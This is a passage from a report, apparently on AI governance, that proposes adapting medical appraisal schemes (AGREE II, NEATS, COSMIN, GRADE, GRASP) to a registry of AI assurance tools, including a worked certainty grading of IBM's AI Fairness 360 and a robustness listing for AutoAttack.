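A robustness listing needs to state the threat model (what the tester assumes an attacker can do, or which natural changes the test covers), the strength of the test, the date of the last re-test, and the conditions the test does not cover. An entry for AutoAttack might look like this.

| Item | Entry for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An attacker with full access to the model changes each colour value by up to 8 out of 255 |
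| Test strength | Four attacks, 100 steps for each gradient-based one; optimality of at least 99% on eight models (Scionis and colleagues) |
| Last re-test | July 2026 |
| Not covered | Natural changes, rotations, larger alterations, corrupted training data and language models |
| Known failure | Can greatly overstate the robustness of unusual defences, such as Ensemble Everything Everywhere |

ART's developers could write the threat model and the exclusions today. They could measure the strength of its image attacks with AttackBench, which is public and lets them score a new implementation without re-running the others.

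## Adapting the criteria used to appraise clinical guidelines

Even if a tool's maker supplied all the information suggested so far, two members of a registry's staff might judge it differently. Medicine has a similar problem with clinical guidelines, which advise doctors and patients on the care of a condition. *Recommendations for Diagnosis and Treatment of Lumbosacral Radicular Pain* (Khorami, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) compared 23 guidelines on back pain that spreads down the leg. Six suggested paracetamol, but a Belgian one advised against it.

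Few doctors have time to check the research behind every guideline, so researchers have written instruments for appraising them. An appraisal is a structured judgement, against written criteria, of how something was developed, tested and reported. *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* cites a 2013 review that found 40 such instruments. An early one appeared in *Guidelines for Clinical Practice* (1992), from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. The committee behind it wanted to prevent a guideline from getting a good rating for its procedures if it contradicted the scientific evidence. The same risk applies when adapting these instruments to assurance tools.

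### AGREE II

The most widely used instrument is AGREE II, short for Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation. An international group published the original in 2003, and a successor group, the AGREE Next Steps Consortium, revised it in 2009. The manual, *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (2009), sets out 23 items in six domains.

| Domain | Items | What appraisers look for |
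|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | The guideline's objective, the health questions it answers, and the population it covers |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | The professions in the development group, the views of patients or the public, and the intended users |
| Rigour of development | 8 | How the developers found, selected and weighed evidence, reached their recommendations, obtained outside review and plan to update |
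| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Specific recommendations, the alternatives to them, and whether readers can find the main ones |
| Applicability | 4 | Barriers to use, practical aids, costs, and criteria for monitoring |
| Editorial independence | 2 | The funder's influence and the developers' competing interests |

Appraisers rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The manual lists criteria for every item. For competing interests, for example, a guideline should describe which types of interest the developers considered, how they asked about them, what they found, and how the interests affected the work. An item gets a 1 if the guideline contains no relevant information, and a 7 if the reporting is exceptional and meets all the criteria. The manual does not define each rating from 2 to 6, so appraisers must use their judgement.

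Appraisers then rate the guideline's overall quality, again from 1 to 7, and say whether they would recommend it for use (yes, yes with modifications, or no). They take the 23 items into account, but no formula converts the item ratings into either judgement.

Each domain does have a formula:

domain score = (points obtained − minimum possible) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) × 100%

Suppose two appraisers rate the two items on editorial independence and give 12 points in total. The minimum is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and the maximum is 2 × 2 × 7 = 28, so the score is

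(12 − 4) / (28 − 4) = 8/24 = 33%

Subtracting the minimum ensures that a guideline with no information on either item scores 0%. Simply dividing the points by the maximum would give it 14%.

The 12 points could come from four 3s, or from two 5s for funding and two 1s for competing interests. *An Evaluation of Web-Based Clinical Practice Guidelines for Managing Problems* (Norberg, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports a case like the second. One Australian guideline on cannabis use averaged 4.25 for the funder's influence and 1.25 for competing interests, which produced a domain score of 29%. A registry that published only the 29% would hide that the guideline said almost nothing about competing interests, so registries should publish the item ratings too.

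The Consortium advises against combining the six domain scores into one. If an assurance tool's scores were combined, attractive documentation could make up for a failure to disclose who paid for the tests.

Norberg and colleagues also found that AGREE II revealed differences in quality that practitioners did not report. Four appraisers used it to score seven guidelines, which fell into three groups, from high to very low quality. In a survey of 166 people who treat cannabis users, the ratings from those who had read the guidelines put all seven in one group of acceptable quality. The practitioners may have been right about how useful the guidelines were in a consultation, but they could not easily see how the developers had handled evidence or competing interests. Users' star ratings and comments on a software tool probably have the same limitation.

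### NEATS, an instrument built for a registry

A closer precedent for AI registries is NEATS (National Guideline Clearinghouse Extent of Adherence to Trustworthy Standards), which Jue, Cunningham and colleagues (2019) describe in *Developing and testing the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's National Guideline*. The Clearinghouse was a public registry of guidelines that a US health agency ran until 2018. NEATS has 15 items, based on standards that the Institute of Medicine published in 2011. Appraisers answer three items yes or no, with "unknown" also allowed for two of them, and rate the other 12 from 1 to 5.

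Appraisers answer yes or no to whether the guideline explicitly discloses its funding source, and they rate financial conflicts of interest on the five-point scale. For the top rating, the guideline has to give details of each panel member's interests, explain how these may have affected the work, and describe what the panel did about them, such as excluding a member from a decision. A scale suits conflicts of interest because panels can manage them more or less well, while a yes-or-no answer is enough to record whether funding was disclosed.

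Even a yes-or-no question about funding can cause confusion. *Adherence of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Pharmacologic Treatments of Hospitalized Patients* (Burns, Laird and colleagues, 2021) applied NEATS to 32 COVID-19 guidelines. It states in one passage that seven explicitly reported their funding sources, and in another that 18 explicitly disclosed funding information. The larger number may include guidelines that declared they had no funding. A registry could avoid this problem by offering three answers: a named funder, no outside funding, and no statement.

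Ghadimi, Guyatt and Brignardello-Petersen (2024) raise a more serious problem in *Modifications to the NEATS instrument for more appropriate and reproducible assessment of guidelines trustworthiness*. Developers can satisfy several items by reporting what they did, even if they did it badly. For example, a panel that lists its databases, search terms and dates satisfies the item on searching, even if it used one database, poor search terms and an old cut-off date. Ghadimi and colleagues changed the item to require an adequate choice of databases and an up-to-date search that matches the question. Their version also requires panels to manage conflicts of interest "appropriately".

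They also wrote a series of questions for each item that lead the appraiser to a rating. If the answer to the first question is "no" or "unclear", the item gets the lowest rating. They merged related items, leaving ten, and marked four as critical: conflicts of interest, the selection of studies, the synthesis of evidence, and the strength of recommendations. They developed these changes in their own research project and have not formally validated them.

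The same rewording would improve questions about assurance tools. "Does the maker describe the test data?" is easy to answer, but the answer can be yes even when the data are unsuitable. "Do the test data include the kind of AI system the tool is meant for?" takes more expertise to answer and is much closer to what a buyer needs to know.

### AGREE II and guidance on AI

In *Guidelines, Consensus Statements, and Standards for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), four appraisers used AGREE II to assess 36 guidance documents on medical AI. The overall scores averaged 4.0 out of 7 and ranged from 2.2 to 5.5.

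*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, September 2026) appraised 16 documents on AI in medical imaging. The median score was 86.1% for clarity but only 35.4% for rigour of development. The appraisers recommended four documents as they stood and 12 with modifications. They kept all 23 items of the appraisal instrument and wrote guidance on how each one applied to checklists and position papers, which they first tried out on three documents. This is a good procedure for anyone adapting the instrument.

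All of these documents give advice about AI. No published study appears to apply AGREE II to assurance tools themselves, so the adaptation below is an untested proposal.

### The six domains for an assurance tool

The answers in this table are invented, and concern a tool that compares selection rates in CV-screening models.

| Domain | Question about the tool | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
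| Scope and purpose | What does it check, in which AI systems, and for what use? | "The gap in selection rates between men and women, for models that accept or reject CVs" | "Promotes fairness in every industry" |
| Stakeholder involvement | Whom did the makers consult, and who should use the tool? | "We interviewed 20 applicants and 10 recruiters, and added rejection rates at their request. For HR analysts" | "Developed with leading experts" |
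| Rigour of development | How did the makers design, test and update it? | "We planted a bias in 100 models and left 100 without one. Here are both error rates and the test plan" | "Extensively tested in-house" |
| Clarity of presentation | Can a user tell what a result means? | "A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. With 50 applicants per group, false alarms are common" | A green tick labelled "fair" |
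| Applicability | What does a user need to run it properly? | "At least 500 applicants per group, an analyst and two days. A file with known answers is included" | "Easy to integrate" |
| Independence | Who paid for the tool and its tests, and who gains from a good result? | "The vendor paid. A university team ran the tests and was free to publish any result" | No statement |

Most of the items are easy to adapt. Under scope, the guideline's objective becomes the property that the tool checks, the health question becomes the maker's claim, and the patient population becomes the kinds of AI system covered, including any that the maker excludes. Under stakeholder involvement, appraisers would check whether the maker's team includes the relevant disciplines, such as employment law for a hiring metric. The item on patients' views becomes an item on the views of people affected by the AI system.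 This item matters most for fairness tools, because people disagree about what fairness is. The item on target users needs no change.

The eight items on rigour need more rewriting.

| Guideline item | Question about the tool |
|---|---|
| Systematic search for evidence | Did the makers look for all existing tests of the method, including unfavourable ones? |
| Criteria for selecting evidence | How did they choose the datasets and AI systems in their own tests? |
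| Strengths and limitations of the evidence | Do they explain how their tests could mislead? |
| Method for reaching recommendations | How did they choose the metric, the default settings and any threshold? |
| Benefits, side effects and risks | Do they report missed faults and false alarms, and what each could cost? |
| Link between recommendations and evidence | Can a reader trace each claim to the test behind it? |
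| External review before publication | Did anyone outside the team test the tool before release? |
| Procedure for updating | What would prompt a new test? |

The question about defaults and thresholds would have been useful for tools discussed earlier. Several fairness toolkits took their 0.8 threshold from a guideline for US regulators, and ART's default number of restarts weakened one of its attacks in AttackBench. For a robustness tool, the answer to the last question should cover new attacks as well as new versions of the software.

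Under clarity, the tool's output should state what a user can conclude, the documentation should describe the alternatives (such as the different ways SHAP can fill in missing features), and users should be able to find the main limitations quickly. Under applicability, the items on barriers, practical aids and costs become questions about data requirements, worked examples and computing time. The fourth item, on monitoring, becomes whether users can check their own installation, for instance by running it on a file with known answers.

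Independence is the hardest domain to transfer. AGREE II requires a statement that the funder's views did not influence the guideline. A company that builds and sells a tool is its own funder, so it cannot credibly claim that the funder had no influence. For such tools, it is more useful to ask who ran the tests and whether the company could have stopped the testers from publishing a bad result.

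Some items will not apply to every tool. AGREE II has no "not applicable" rating. The Consortium discourages leaving items out, but it allows appraisers to skip an item, or to rate it 1 and explain why, if they decide which to do in advance. Appraisers who skip items have to recalculate the minimum and maximum scores.

### Four things guidelines do not need

A registry would also have to record some facts about software that AGREE II does not cover.

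- **Version.** Developers can change a tool's results by changing a default setting, and users may not notice. The listing should give the version that someone tested and the version now on offer.
- **Code availability.** A doctor can read a whole guideline, but the buyer of a closed tool can't inspect its calculations. The listing should state whether outsiders can read the code or, failing that, run the tool on systems of their own choice.
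- **Failure conditions.** Guidelines also have exceptions, and AGREE II gives credit for stating them. But a doctor may notice that a recommendation doesn't suit a patient, whereas a metric gives no such warning. There is a precedent in CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for clinical trials of AI, which according to Wang and colleagues standardises how researchers analyse cases where the AI made errors.
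- **Test data.** The listing should identify the test data and state whether the developers also used them to tune the tool.

A registry should keep details such as a tool's version and the number of models it was tested on out of the domain scores. "Version 3.2, tested on 200 models" is more useful to a buyer than a rating of 6 for version control.

### Advice and measurement

A more basic difference is that guidelines are meant to direct what doctors do, while most assurance tools, such as fairness metrics and robustness tests, take measurements. Medicine has separate standards for measuring instruments. The best known come from COSMIN (COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments), an international group of researchers who work mainly on questionnaires that patients fill in about their own health.

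Reviewers using COSMIN judge a study's methods and its result separately. They rate the methods as very good, adequate, doubtful or inadequate. The overall rating is the lowest one given for any relevant standard, so strengths elsewhere can't offset a serious flaw. They then rate the result as sufficient, insufficient or indeterminate. For instance, a questionnaire's reliability is usually rated sufficient if a standard measure of agreement is at least 0.70.

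The separation would be valuable for assurance tools. Suppose one maker tests a tool on five faulty models and it detects all five, while another maker carefully tests a different tool on 200 faulty models and it detects 60. The first study is too small to rely on, while the second is well designed but shows a poor result, since the tool missed 70% of the faulty models. Under AGREE II, the second maker could still earn high marks for rigour by reporting the study clearly.

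COSMIN covers some properties that have no counterpart in AGREE II. One is measurement error, or how much a score varies when the thing measured has not changed. Another is responsiveness, or whether the score changes when the thing measured does. A tester could check responsiveness by repairing a known fault in an AI system and seeing whether the tool's score improves. The randomisation tests for saliency maps work similarly, by destroying what a model has learned and checking whether the explanation changes.

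COSMIN doesn't transfer perfectly either. Some of its standards cover translated questionnaires or correlations between a questionnaire's items, which don't apply to a single ratio of selection rates. Some assurance tools also don't take measurements. An algorithm that reduces bias is more like a treatment. A framework that lists whom an assessor should interview and what to record is fairly close to a guideline, so the AGREE II questions suit it best.

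A registry needs questions about both process and test results, because many tools may have no results to publish, and readers can't interpret the results that exist without knowing who produced them and how they chose the data. It also needs a way to decide how much confidence several studies deserve together. Medicine uses a system called GRADE for this.

### A well-documented tool can still be wrong

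The Consortium acknowledges that AGREE II does not assess the clinical validity of a guideline's recommendations. The University of Pennsylvania's *CEP Trustworthy Guideline Appraisal Tool* (2014) tries to address a related problem by distinguishing weak documentation, such as having no documented plan for updates, from weak guidance, such as outdated recommendations.

An AI registry could make the same distinction by recording separately how well a tool's development was reported and how the tool performed in independent testing. For a popular open-source metric with little documentation, the entries might be "development poorly reported" and "independent test found few errors". A commercial product could have well-reported development but many errors in independent testing, and its buyer would be worse off than a user of the open-source metric.

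AGREE II has some evidence behind it. In *Development of the AGREE II, part 1*, participants appraised a guideline and answered questions about adopting it, and the scores in five of the six domains predicted their answers. Norberg and colleagues cite another study in which AGREE II distinguished material that researchers had deliberately written to be of high or low quality. Planting a fault tests an assurance tool in a similar way. This is reasonable evidence that appraisers can recognise good development and reporting, but it does not show that patients do better when their doctors follow high-scoring guidelines.

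### Cut-off scores

The Consortium has not set a pass mark for domain scores, and the AGREE Research Trust's *AGREE II Instrument* explains that the relative importance of the domains depends on the user's needs. Reviewers have therefore made up their own rules, with inconsistent results. Registries will also be tempted to turn the scores into a pass mark.

For example, Norberg and colleagues gave a 2006 guideline from the American Psychiatric Association 83% for scope, 43% for stakeholder involvement, 81% for rigour, 68% for clarity, 51% for applicability and 56% for independence. Tseng, Brar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, call a guideline high quality if every domain reaches 50%, so this one would not qualify because of its score for stakeholder involvement. Khorami and colleagues count the domains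 that reach 60%, and this guideline's three would make it "average". *Guidelines for treating child and adolescent obesity* requires 60% for rigour and for at least two other domains, so this guideline would be acceptable. *An Overview and Quality Assessment of European National Guidelines for Screening and Treatment of Developmental Dysplasia of the Hip* averages the six domains, and this guideline's mean of 64% would count as "sufficient".

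Some reviews also depart from the manual. *Systematic review of clinical practice guidelines in the diagnosis and management of thyroid nodules and cancer* attributes a threshold of 50% in all domains to AGREE II, although the manual contains no such threshold. *Guidelines for the nursing management of gestational diabetes mellitus* adds all 23 ratings into one total out of 161 and accepts guidelines that reach 60%. Because the lowest possible total is 23, that pass mark equals only about 53% on a scale that starts from zero.

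A vendor whose tool narrowly missed a registry's pass mark could reasonably object that another published rule would have passed it. If a registry needs a minimum, it would do better to require specific facts, such as a disclosed funder and at least one test on known faults, and to publish the requirement before appraising any tools.

### Agreement between appraisers

The Consortium recommends at least two appraisers for each guideline, and preferably four. A worked example in its manual shows why. Four appraisers give a guideline 17, 19, 9 and 8 points out of 21 for scope and purpose, resulting in a domain score of 57%. The score would have been 83% with only the first two appraisers and 31% with only the last two.

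Researchers usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than differences between appraisers, and it equals 1 when appraisers agree perfectly. Khorami and colleagues cite an earlier study with four appraisers, in which the ICCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.93. Their two appraisers had excellent agreement (0.75 or above) on five domains and on the overall rating, but fair agreement (0.40 to 0.59) on clarity of presentation. Clarity may be more a matter of taste, but the estimates were imprecise because the study covered only 23 guidelines.

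In the study by Norberg and colleagues, the ICCs for four appraisers ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. An intermediary then asked the appraisers to reconsider any rating that differed from the others by more than two points. They changed 50 of their 672 ratings, and the range rose to between 0.89 and 0.96. These figures measure agreement across the items within each guideline, so they can't be compared directly with those of Khorami and colleagues. Ochman and colleagues also discussed large differences, but only to clear up misunderstandings, and kept the original ratings. A registry should probably do the same, because real disagreement between appraisers is useful information for a buyer.

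A standard formula shows how much extra appraisers help. If a single appraiser's ratings have reliability *r*, the average of *k* appraisers has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If *r*, the reliability of one appraiser's score, is 0.5, averaging the scores of two appraisers raises reliability to 0.67, and averaging four raises it to 0.80. Doubling the number of appraisers to eight adds only another 0.09.

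Who the appraisers are matters as well as how many there are. According to *Development of the AGREE II, part 1*, guideline developers gave lower ratings than clinicians or policy-makers did. If toolmakers are similarly strict about each other's work, a registry that used only officials as appraisers might give higher ratings than one that also used toolmakers. High agreement among the officials would not rule this out, because they could all be equally lenient.

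All of these figures come from medical guidelines, and most of the appraisers had trained with AGREE II materials. Appraisers could well agree less about technical documentation, particularly on whether a test dataset is suitable. Before publishing any scores, a registry could ask four appraisers, including at least one toolmaker with no stake in the tools, to rate about 30 listings independently. It could then calculate the ICC for each domain and rewrite the questions on which the appraisers disagreed most.

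## Grading how far the evidence supports a tool's claims

A buyer might find three studies of a fairness tool: one by its maker, one on data from another country, and one that found no benefit. AGREE II would help the buyer judge how the maker developed and reported the tool, but not how much confidence the three studies together justify. Medical guideline panels often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development, and Evaluation) to judge that confidence.

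### How GRADE works

A panel using GRADE rates the evidence for one claim at a time. There might be strong evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure but weak evidence that it prevents strokes, and a single rating would hide the difference. According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, the rating reflects how confident reviewers are that the estimated effect on an outcome is the true one.

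The grading has four levels. The definitions below are from *Methodological challenges in appraising evidence on diagnostic testing for WHO guidelines* (Chou, Easterbrook and Hellard, 2017). The standard wording is from *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews.

| Certainty | Meaning | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate | The treatment "reduces" the risk |
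| Moderate | Further research is likely to have an important impact on that confidence | It "probably reduces" the risk |
| Low | Further research is very likely to have such an impact, and likely to change the estimate | It "may reduce" the risk |
| Very low | Any estimate is very uncertain | Its effects are "very uncertain" |

Evidence from randomised trials of a treatment starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision or publication bias. A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two.

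Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would all make it look smaller. A fairness tool would show a dose effect if teams that ran it more often ended up with smaller disparities. As an example of bias, if the companies that adopted a tool started with the worst models but still ended up with fairer ones than their competitors, the comparison probably understates the benefit.

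GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, because the strength also depends on costs, harms and what patients want. A registry that makes no recommendations would need only the certainty rating.

### Accuracy and benefit in the WHO hepatitis guidelines

A blood test can be accurate and still not help patients, for instance if the disease has no treatment. GRADE therefore assesses a test's accuracy separately from its benefit to patients. Well-conducted observational studies can measure accuracy reliably, so GRADE initially rates their evidence of accuracy as high certainty. But they provide only indirect evidence that testing improves health.

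The World Health Organization (WHO) faced this problem when it wrote its first guidelines on testing for chronic hepatitis B and C. The reviews it commissioned found little or no evidence on how testing affected patients, so the panel had to rely on accuracy. A test for a hepatitis C virus protein had consistent and precise accuracy results from studies without serious flaws. The panel still rated the evidence for recommending it as moderate, because the test was slightly less accurate than the standard one and the effect of that difference on patients was unknown. Chou and colleagues count 25 recommendations, of which 14 were based on low or very low quality evidence and 11 on low-to-moderate or moderate quality evidence. Indirectness was one of the reasons for these ratings.

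The panel's reasons for accepting accuracy as a substitute for health outcomes were specific to hepatitis. Effective treatments exist, patients generally accept them, and the tests do little harm. The panel also assumed that people who tested positive could get care.

Few AI assurance tools meet similar conditions. A tool that finds corrupted records in training data comes close, because the developer can delete the records and retrain the model. A fairness metric that flags a hiring model meets them less well, because the employer may ignore the result and the available methods for reducing bias often fail. Good accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of benefit for the metric than for the hepatitis tests, even if their error rates are the same.

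The panel was also willing to recommend a slightly less accurate test if more people would take it. Suppose one test detects 95% of infections but reaches only 40% of infected people, while a simpler one detects 85% and reaches 70%. The first finds 38% of all infections and the second about 60%. The same reasoning could justify recommending a quick check that most development teams would run over a thorough audit that few can afford. But this would require evidence that more teams run the quick check, and Chou and colleagues say that the equivalent question about hepatitis tests still needs research.

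### The five reasons for lowering a rating, in AI terms

All five reasons apply to assurance tools. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Reason | In the hepatitis evidence | For an assurance tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Some studies enrolled only healthy blood donors | The maker chose the alarm threshold after seeing the test results |
| Inconsistency | One type of test had sensitivities from 44% to 100% | A method reduces bias in simple models but increases it in neural networks |
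| Indirectness | Studies measured accuracy, and patients care about their health | All the tests used one dataset on credit, and the buyer screens CVs |
| Imprecision | One specificity estimate was 99%, with a plausible range of 54% to 100% | The tool flagged 9 of 10 biased models |
| Publication bias | Accuracy studies have no widely used register that would reveal unpublished results | The maker tried eight datasets and published the three successes |

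The imprecision in the last column is easy to underestimate. Nine out of ten is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. For 180 out of 200, which is also 90%, it runs from about 85% to 94%. For the hepatitis guidelines, Chou and colleagues suggest treating a sensitivity or specificity as imprecise if its interval spans 10 percentage points, though they admit this figure has no strong empirical basis. By that standard, only the larger study is precise enough.

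Publication bias can make a useless method look effective. Suppose a method has no effect, and its developer tests it on eight tasks with four fairness metrics, which gives 32 results. At the usual 5% significance level, each result has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one such improvement would be 1 − 0.975³², or about 56%. The developer could then publish the method as a success by reporting only that result.

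Indirectness probably matters most for assurance tools. Reviewers look for three gaps between the studies and the user's question, and each has an AI counterpart:

- The population or the treatment differs. Researchers may have tested an older version of the tool, or tested it on an older generation of models. Success in monitoring the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol is indirect evidence about GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.
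- The outcome differs. A study may measure the gap in a model's predictions, when the buyer wants to know whom the company will hire.
- Nobody has compared the options directly. If one team tested tool A on credit models and another tested tool B on hiring models, their scores do not show which tool is better.

Heavy reuse of a dataset can also disguise indirectness as consistency, because studies that share its peculiarities will tend to agree.

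### GRASP, a scheme for grading predictive tools

Medicine has many small prediction tools, such as rules for deciding which knee injuries need an X-ray. Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego (2019) observe in *Developing an Evidence-Based Framework for Grading and Assessment of Predictive Tools* that most have never been put into practice or compared for effectiveness, and that researchers tend to develop new ones instead of testing existing ones. AI assurance tools seem to be in much the same position. The paper's framework, GRASP, grades a tool by how far its evaluation has progressed (the phase), what type of evidence there is at that phase (the level), and whether the results are positive, negative or mixed (the direction).

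| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A1 | At least one good experimental study of the tool's impact in practice |
| A2 | Observational studies of its impact |
| A3 | Subjective studies of its impact, such as expert panel reports |
| B1 | Tests of usability |
| B2 | Estimates of its potential effect |
| C1 | Several validations on outside populations |
| C2 | One validation on an outside population |
| C3 | Validation only on the developers' own population |
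| C0 | Validation failed |

A potential effect is one that researchers calculate before the tool is in wide use. For example, researchers used a model to estimate that a rule for assessing children's head injuries would avoid 20% of CT scans if doctors applied it to every eligible child. The final grade is the highest one for which the evidence is positive, or mixed but positive on balance. When studies conflict, appraisers give priority to high-quality ones that used the tool under the conditions its developers specified.

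Khalifa and colleagues tried the scheme on five tools drawn at random from 107 eligible ones on a medical reference website. The Ottawa knee rule got the highest grade because studies had shown a positive impact in practice. The LACE Index, which predicts readmission to hospital, got the lowest because the only positive evidence for it was about the accuracy of its predictions.

Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego (2019), in *Validating and Updating GRASP*, then asked other researchers about the criteria. They invited 882 people who had published on predictive tools or clinical decision support, and received 81 valid responses (9.2%). Average agreement with the criteria was 4.35 out of 5. Respondents were neutral (2.97) on whether evidence of usability should count for more than evidence of potential effect, and over half suggested ranking potential effect higher. Separately, two researchers with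 four hours' training each graded eight tools independently, and Khalifa and colleagues judged the grading reliable.

The people who replied to the survey found the criteria sensible, but those who liked the idea may have been more likely to reply. The study did not test whether patients do better when doctors choose tools with higher grades.

GRASP may still suit software better than GRADE does. Under GRADE, the evidence that an assurance tool improves decisions would be rated very low for almost every tool. Those ratings would be accurate, but they would not help a buyer choose between a tool that outsiders have tested on 200 models and one that only its maker has tested. Under GRASP, the first could earn a C1 or C2 and the second at most a C3. GRASP's phases also correspond roughly to whether a tool gives right answers, whether people can use it, and whether using it helps.

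One drawback of the ordering is that a small usability study (B1) outranks several careful outside validations (C1), although a tool that is easy to use can still be wrong. The final grade can also hide negative results. Under the rule for assigning it, a tool with several good validations and a trial that found no benefit would keep its C1, so a registry should publish the direction of the evidence at every phase. The experts in the survey also asked for the quality of the studies to be reported. GRADE's five reasons are a good way to judge that quality, and a registry could use them alongside GRASP's phases, which record what researchers have tested.

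### A worked appraisal of AI Fairness 360

IBM's AI Fairness 360 is a good test of this approach because reviews disagree about it. One counts it among validated tools, and another criticises how it measures fairness. The appraisal below grades three claims: that the toolkit computes its metrics correctly, that it reduces measured disparity on new data, and that it leads to fairer decisions in use. GRADE was not written for software, so the starting levels are a matter of judgement.

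The evidence for correct computation comes mainly from the toolkit's makers. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes tests covering the 71 metrics the toolkit then contained, which a testing service runs whenever someone proposes a change to the code. It seems fair to start the rating at high certainty, since comparing an output with a known answer tests the claim directly. But the same team wrote the code and the tests, so a programmer who misread a definition could make the same mistake in both. Lowering the rating by one level for risk of bias gives moderate certainty. An outsider could probably raise it again by calculating the common metrics by hand for a few small datasets and comparing the results with the current version's output.

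Whether a tool computes a metric correctly also depends on how the metric is defined. Bellamy and colleagues define average odds difference as the mean of two gaps between groups, one in false positive rates and one in true positive rates. If women's false positive rate is 10 percentage points higher than men's and their true positive rate is 10 points lower, the gaps cancel out and the metric is zero. Chen and colleagues, in their comparison of bias-reduction methods, use the same name but ignore the sign of each gap, so their version gives 0.10. A tool could compute either version without error, so a listing should include the formula.

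IBM's team itself tested the claim about reducing disparity on the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS datasets, randomly splitting each 25 times into training, tuning and testing data. The results varied by method. On the Adult data, with race as the protected characteristic, a method called reject option classification improved fairness considerably but made the model much less accurate. Two others made no significant difference. Reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence, improved fairness with little loss of accuracy.

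IBM's team also reported that reweighing improved fairness in the datasets themselves, but this is much weaker evidence because the weights are calculated to produce that result. Suppose a company hired 40 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, or 32.5% of applicants overall. The method gives each hired man a weight of 32.5/40, or about 0.81, and each hired woman a weight of 32.5/25, or 1.3. It weights the rejected applicants in the same way, so both groups have a weighted hiring rate of exactly 32.5% before anyone has trained a model. Supporting the claim requires evidence of what a model trained on the weighted data predicts for people it has not seen.

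Most of that evidence comes from the comparison by Chen and colleagues at two London universities, in which fairness improved in 46% of scenarios. Of the 17 methods they tested, 15 ran on AI Fairness 360's code. They tried 938 combinations of method, task and model type 50 times each, and held back a random 30% of the data for testing each time.

| Reason for lowering | Judgement on the study by Chen and colleagues | Levels |
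|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Independent team, public scripts, same tasks with and without each method | 0 |
| Inconsistency | Results depended on the task, model, protected characteristic and metric | −1 |
| Indirectness | The test data came from the same five datasets as the training data, and none concerned hiring | −1 |
| Imprecision | 50 repetitions of each combination | 0 |
| Publication bias | They tested all ten algorithms on the toolkit's homepage, so they did not pick winners | 0 |

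The rating starts at high because these were controlled experiments, then falls to low. In GRADE's wording for low certainty, the toolkit's methods "may reduce" measured disparity on new data. That wording alone is too generous, because "may" conveys the low certainty but not the mixed direction of the results. A listing should also give the 46% figure.

The rating applies to data in rows and columns. According to *fairlib* (2022), a paper presenting a rival toolkit, AI Fairness 360 was built so closely around one machine-learning library, scikit-learn, that it did not support the neural networks standard in work on text and images. Its developers may have changed this since. But for a buyer with a language model, the evidence is indirect enough to lower the rating another level, to very low.

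A smaller disparity isn't always an improvement, since a model that rejects everyone treats all groups equally. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each method with a deliberately crude alternative, which overwrites a random share of the model's predictions with the most common answer. If a method loses more accuracy than the crude alternative for the same gain in fairness, there is little reason to use it.

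None of these studies followed an employer or lender to see whether its decisions became fairer. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) concerns usability rather than fairer decisions. The best available evidence is therefore the measured disparity on stored data, which is only weakly linked to real decisions. Bellamy and colleagues themselves write that the toolkit's metrics and algorithms "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". This indirectness lowers the rating once more, to very low certainty.

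| Claim | Certainty | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Computes its metrics correctly | Moderate | An outside check of the current version against hand-worked answers |
| Reduces measured disparity on new data | Low, with mixed results | Tests on several populations that played no part in training, reported by method |
| Leads to fairer decisions in use | Very low | A comparison of decisions in organisations with and without the toolkit |

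Under GRASP, the toolkit's bias-reduction methods would fall in phase C. Whether Chen and colleagues' study counts as outside validation is debatable. The team was independent, and IBM had not used two of the five datasets in its experiments, but the researchers trained new models on each dataset instead of testing a finished model on a new population.

### How both reviews can be right

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists AI Fairness 360 as an example of a validated tool. It accepts many forms of validation, including hypothetical case studies and tests of code, so IBM's tests and experiments easily qualify. The label "validated" is therefore compatible with moderate certainty on the first claim and low certainty on the second, and it doesn't imply anything about the third.

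Kaye and Dixon object to one component, the Disparate Impact Remover, whose documentation cites 2015 research that based a measure of disparity on the four-fifths rule. They question whether the measure suits the settings where people use it, which bears on the third claim. They worked from documents and published research and did not test the software.

The objection is stronger for some uses than for others. The Disparate Impact Remover edits a model's inputs to make groups fare more equally, while keeping the order of people within each group. Someone could use it without applying a cut-off of 0.8. The toolkit's web demonstration is more of a concern. Bellamy and colleagues explain that user feedback led them to show a coloured range of values considered fair or biased, and the tutorial that Watkins and colleagues examined used the four-fifths threshold. A coloured range is easier to read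 than a bare ratio, but it also encourages users to assume that the threshold settles whether a model is fair.

### Objections to grading

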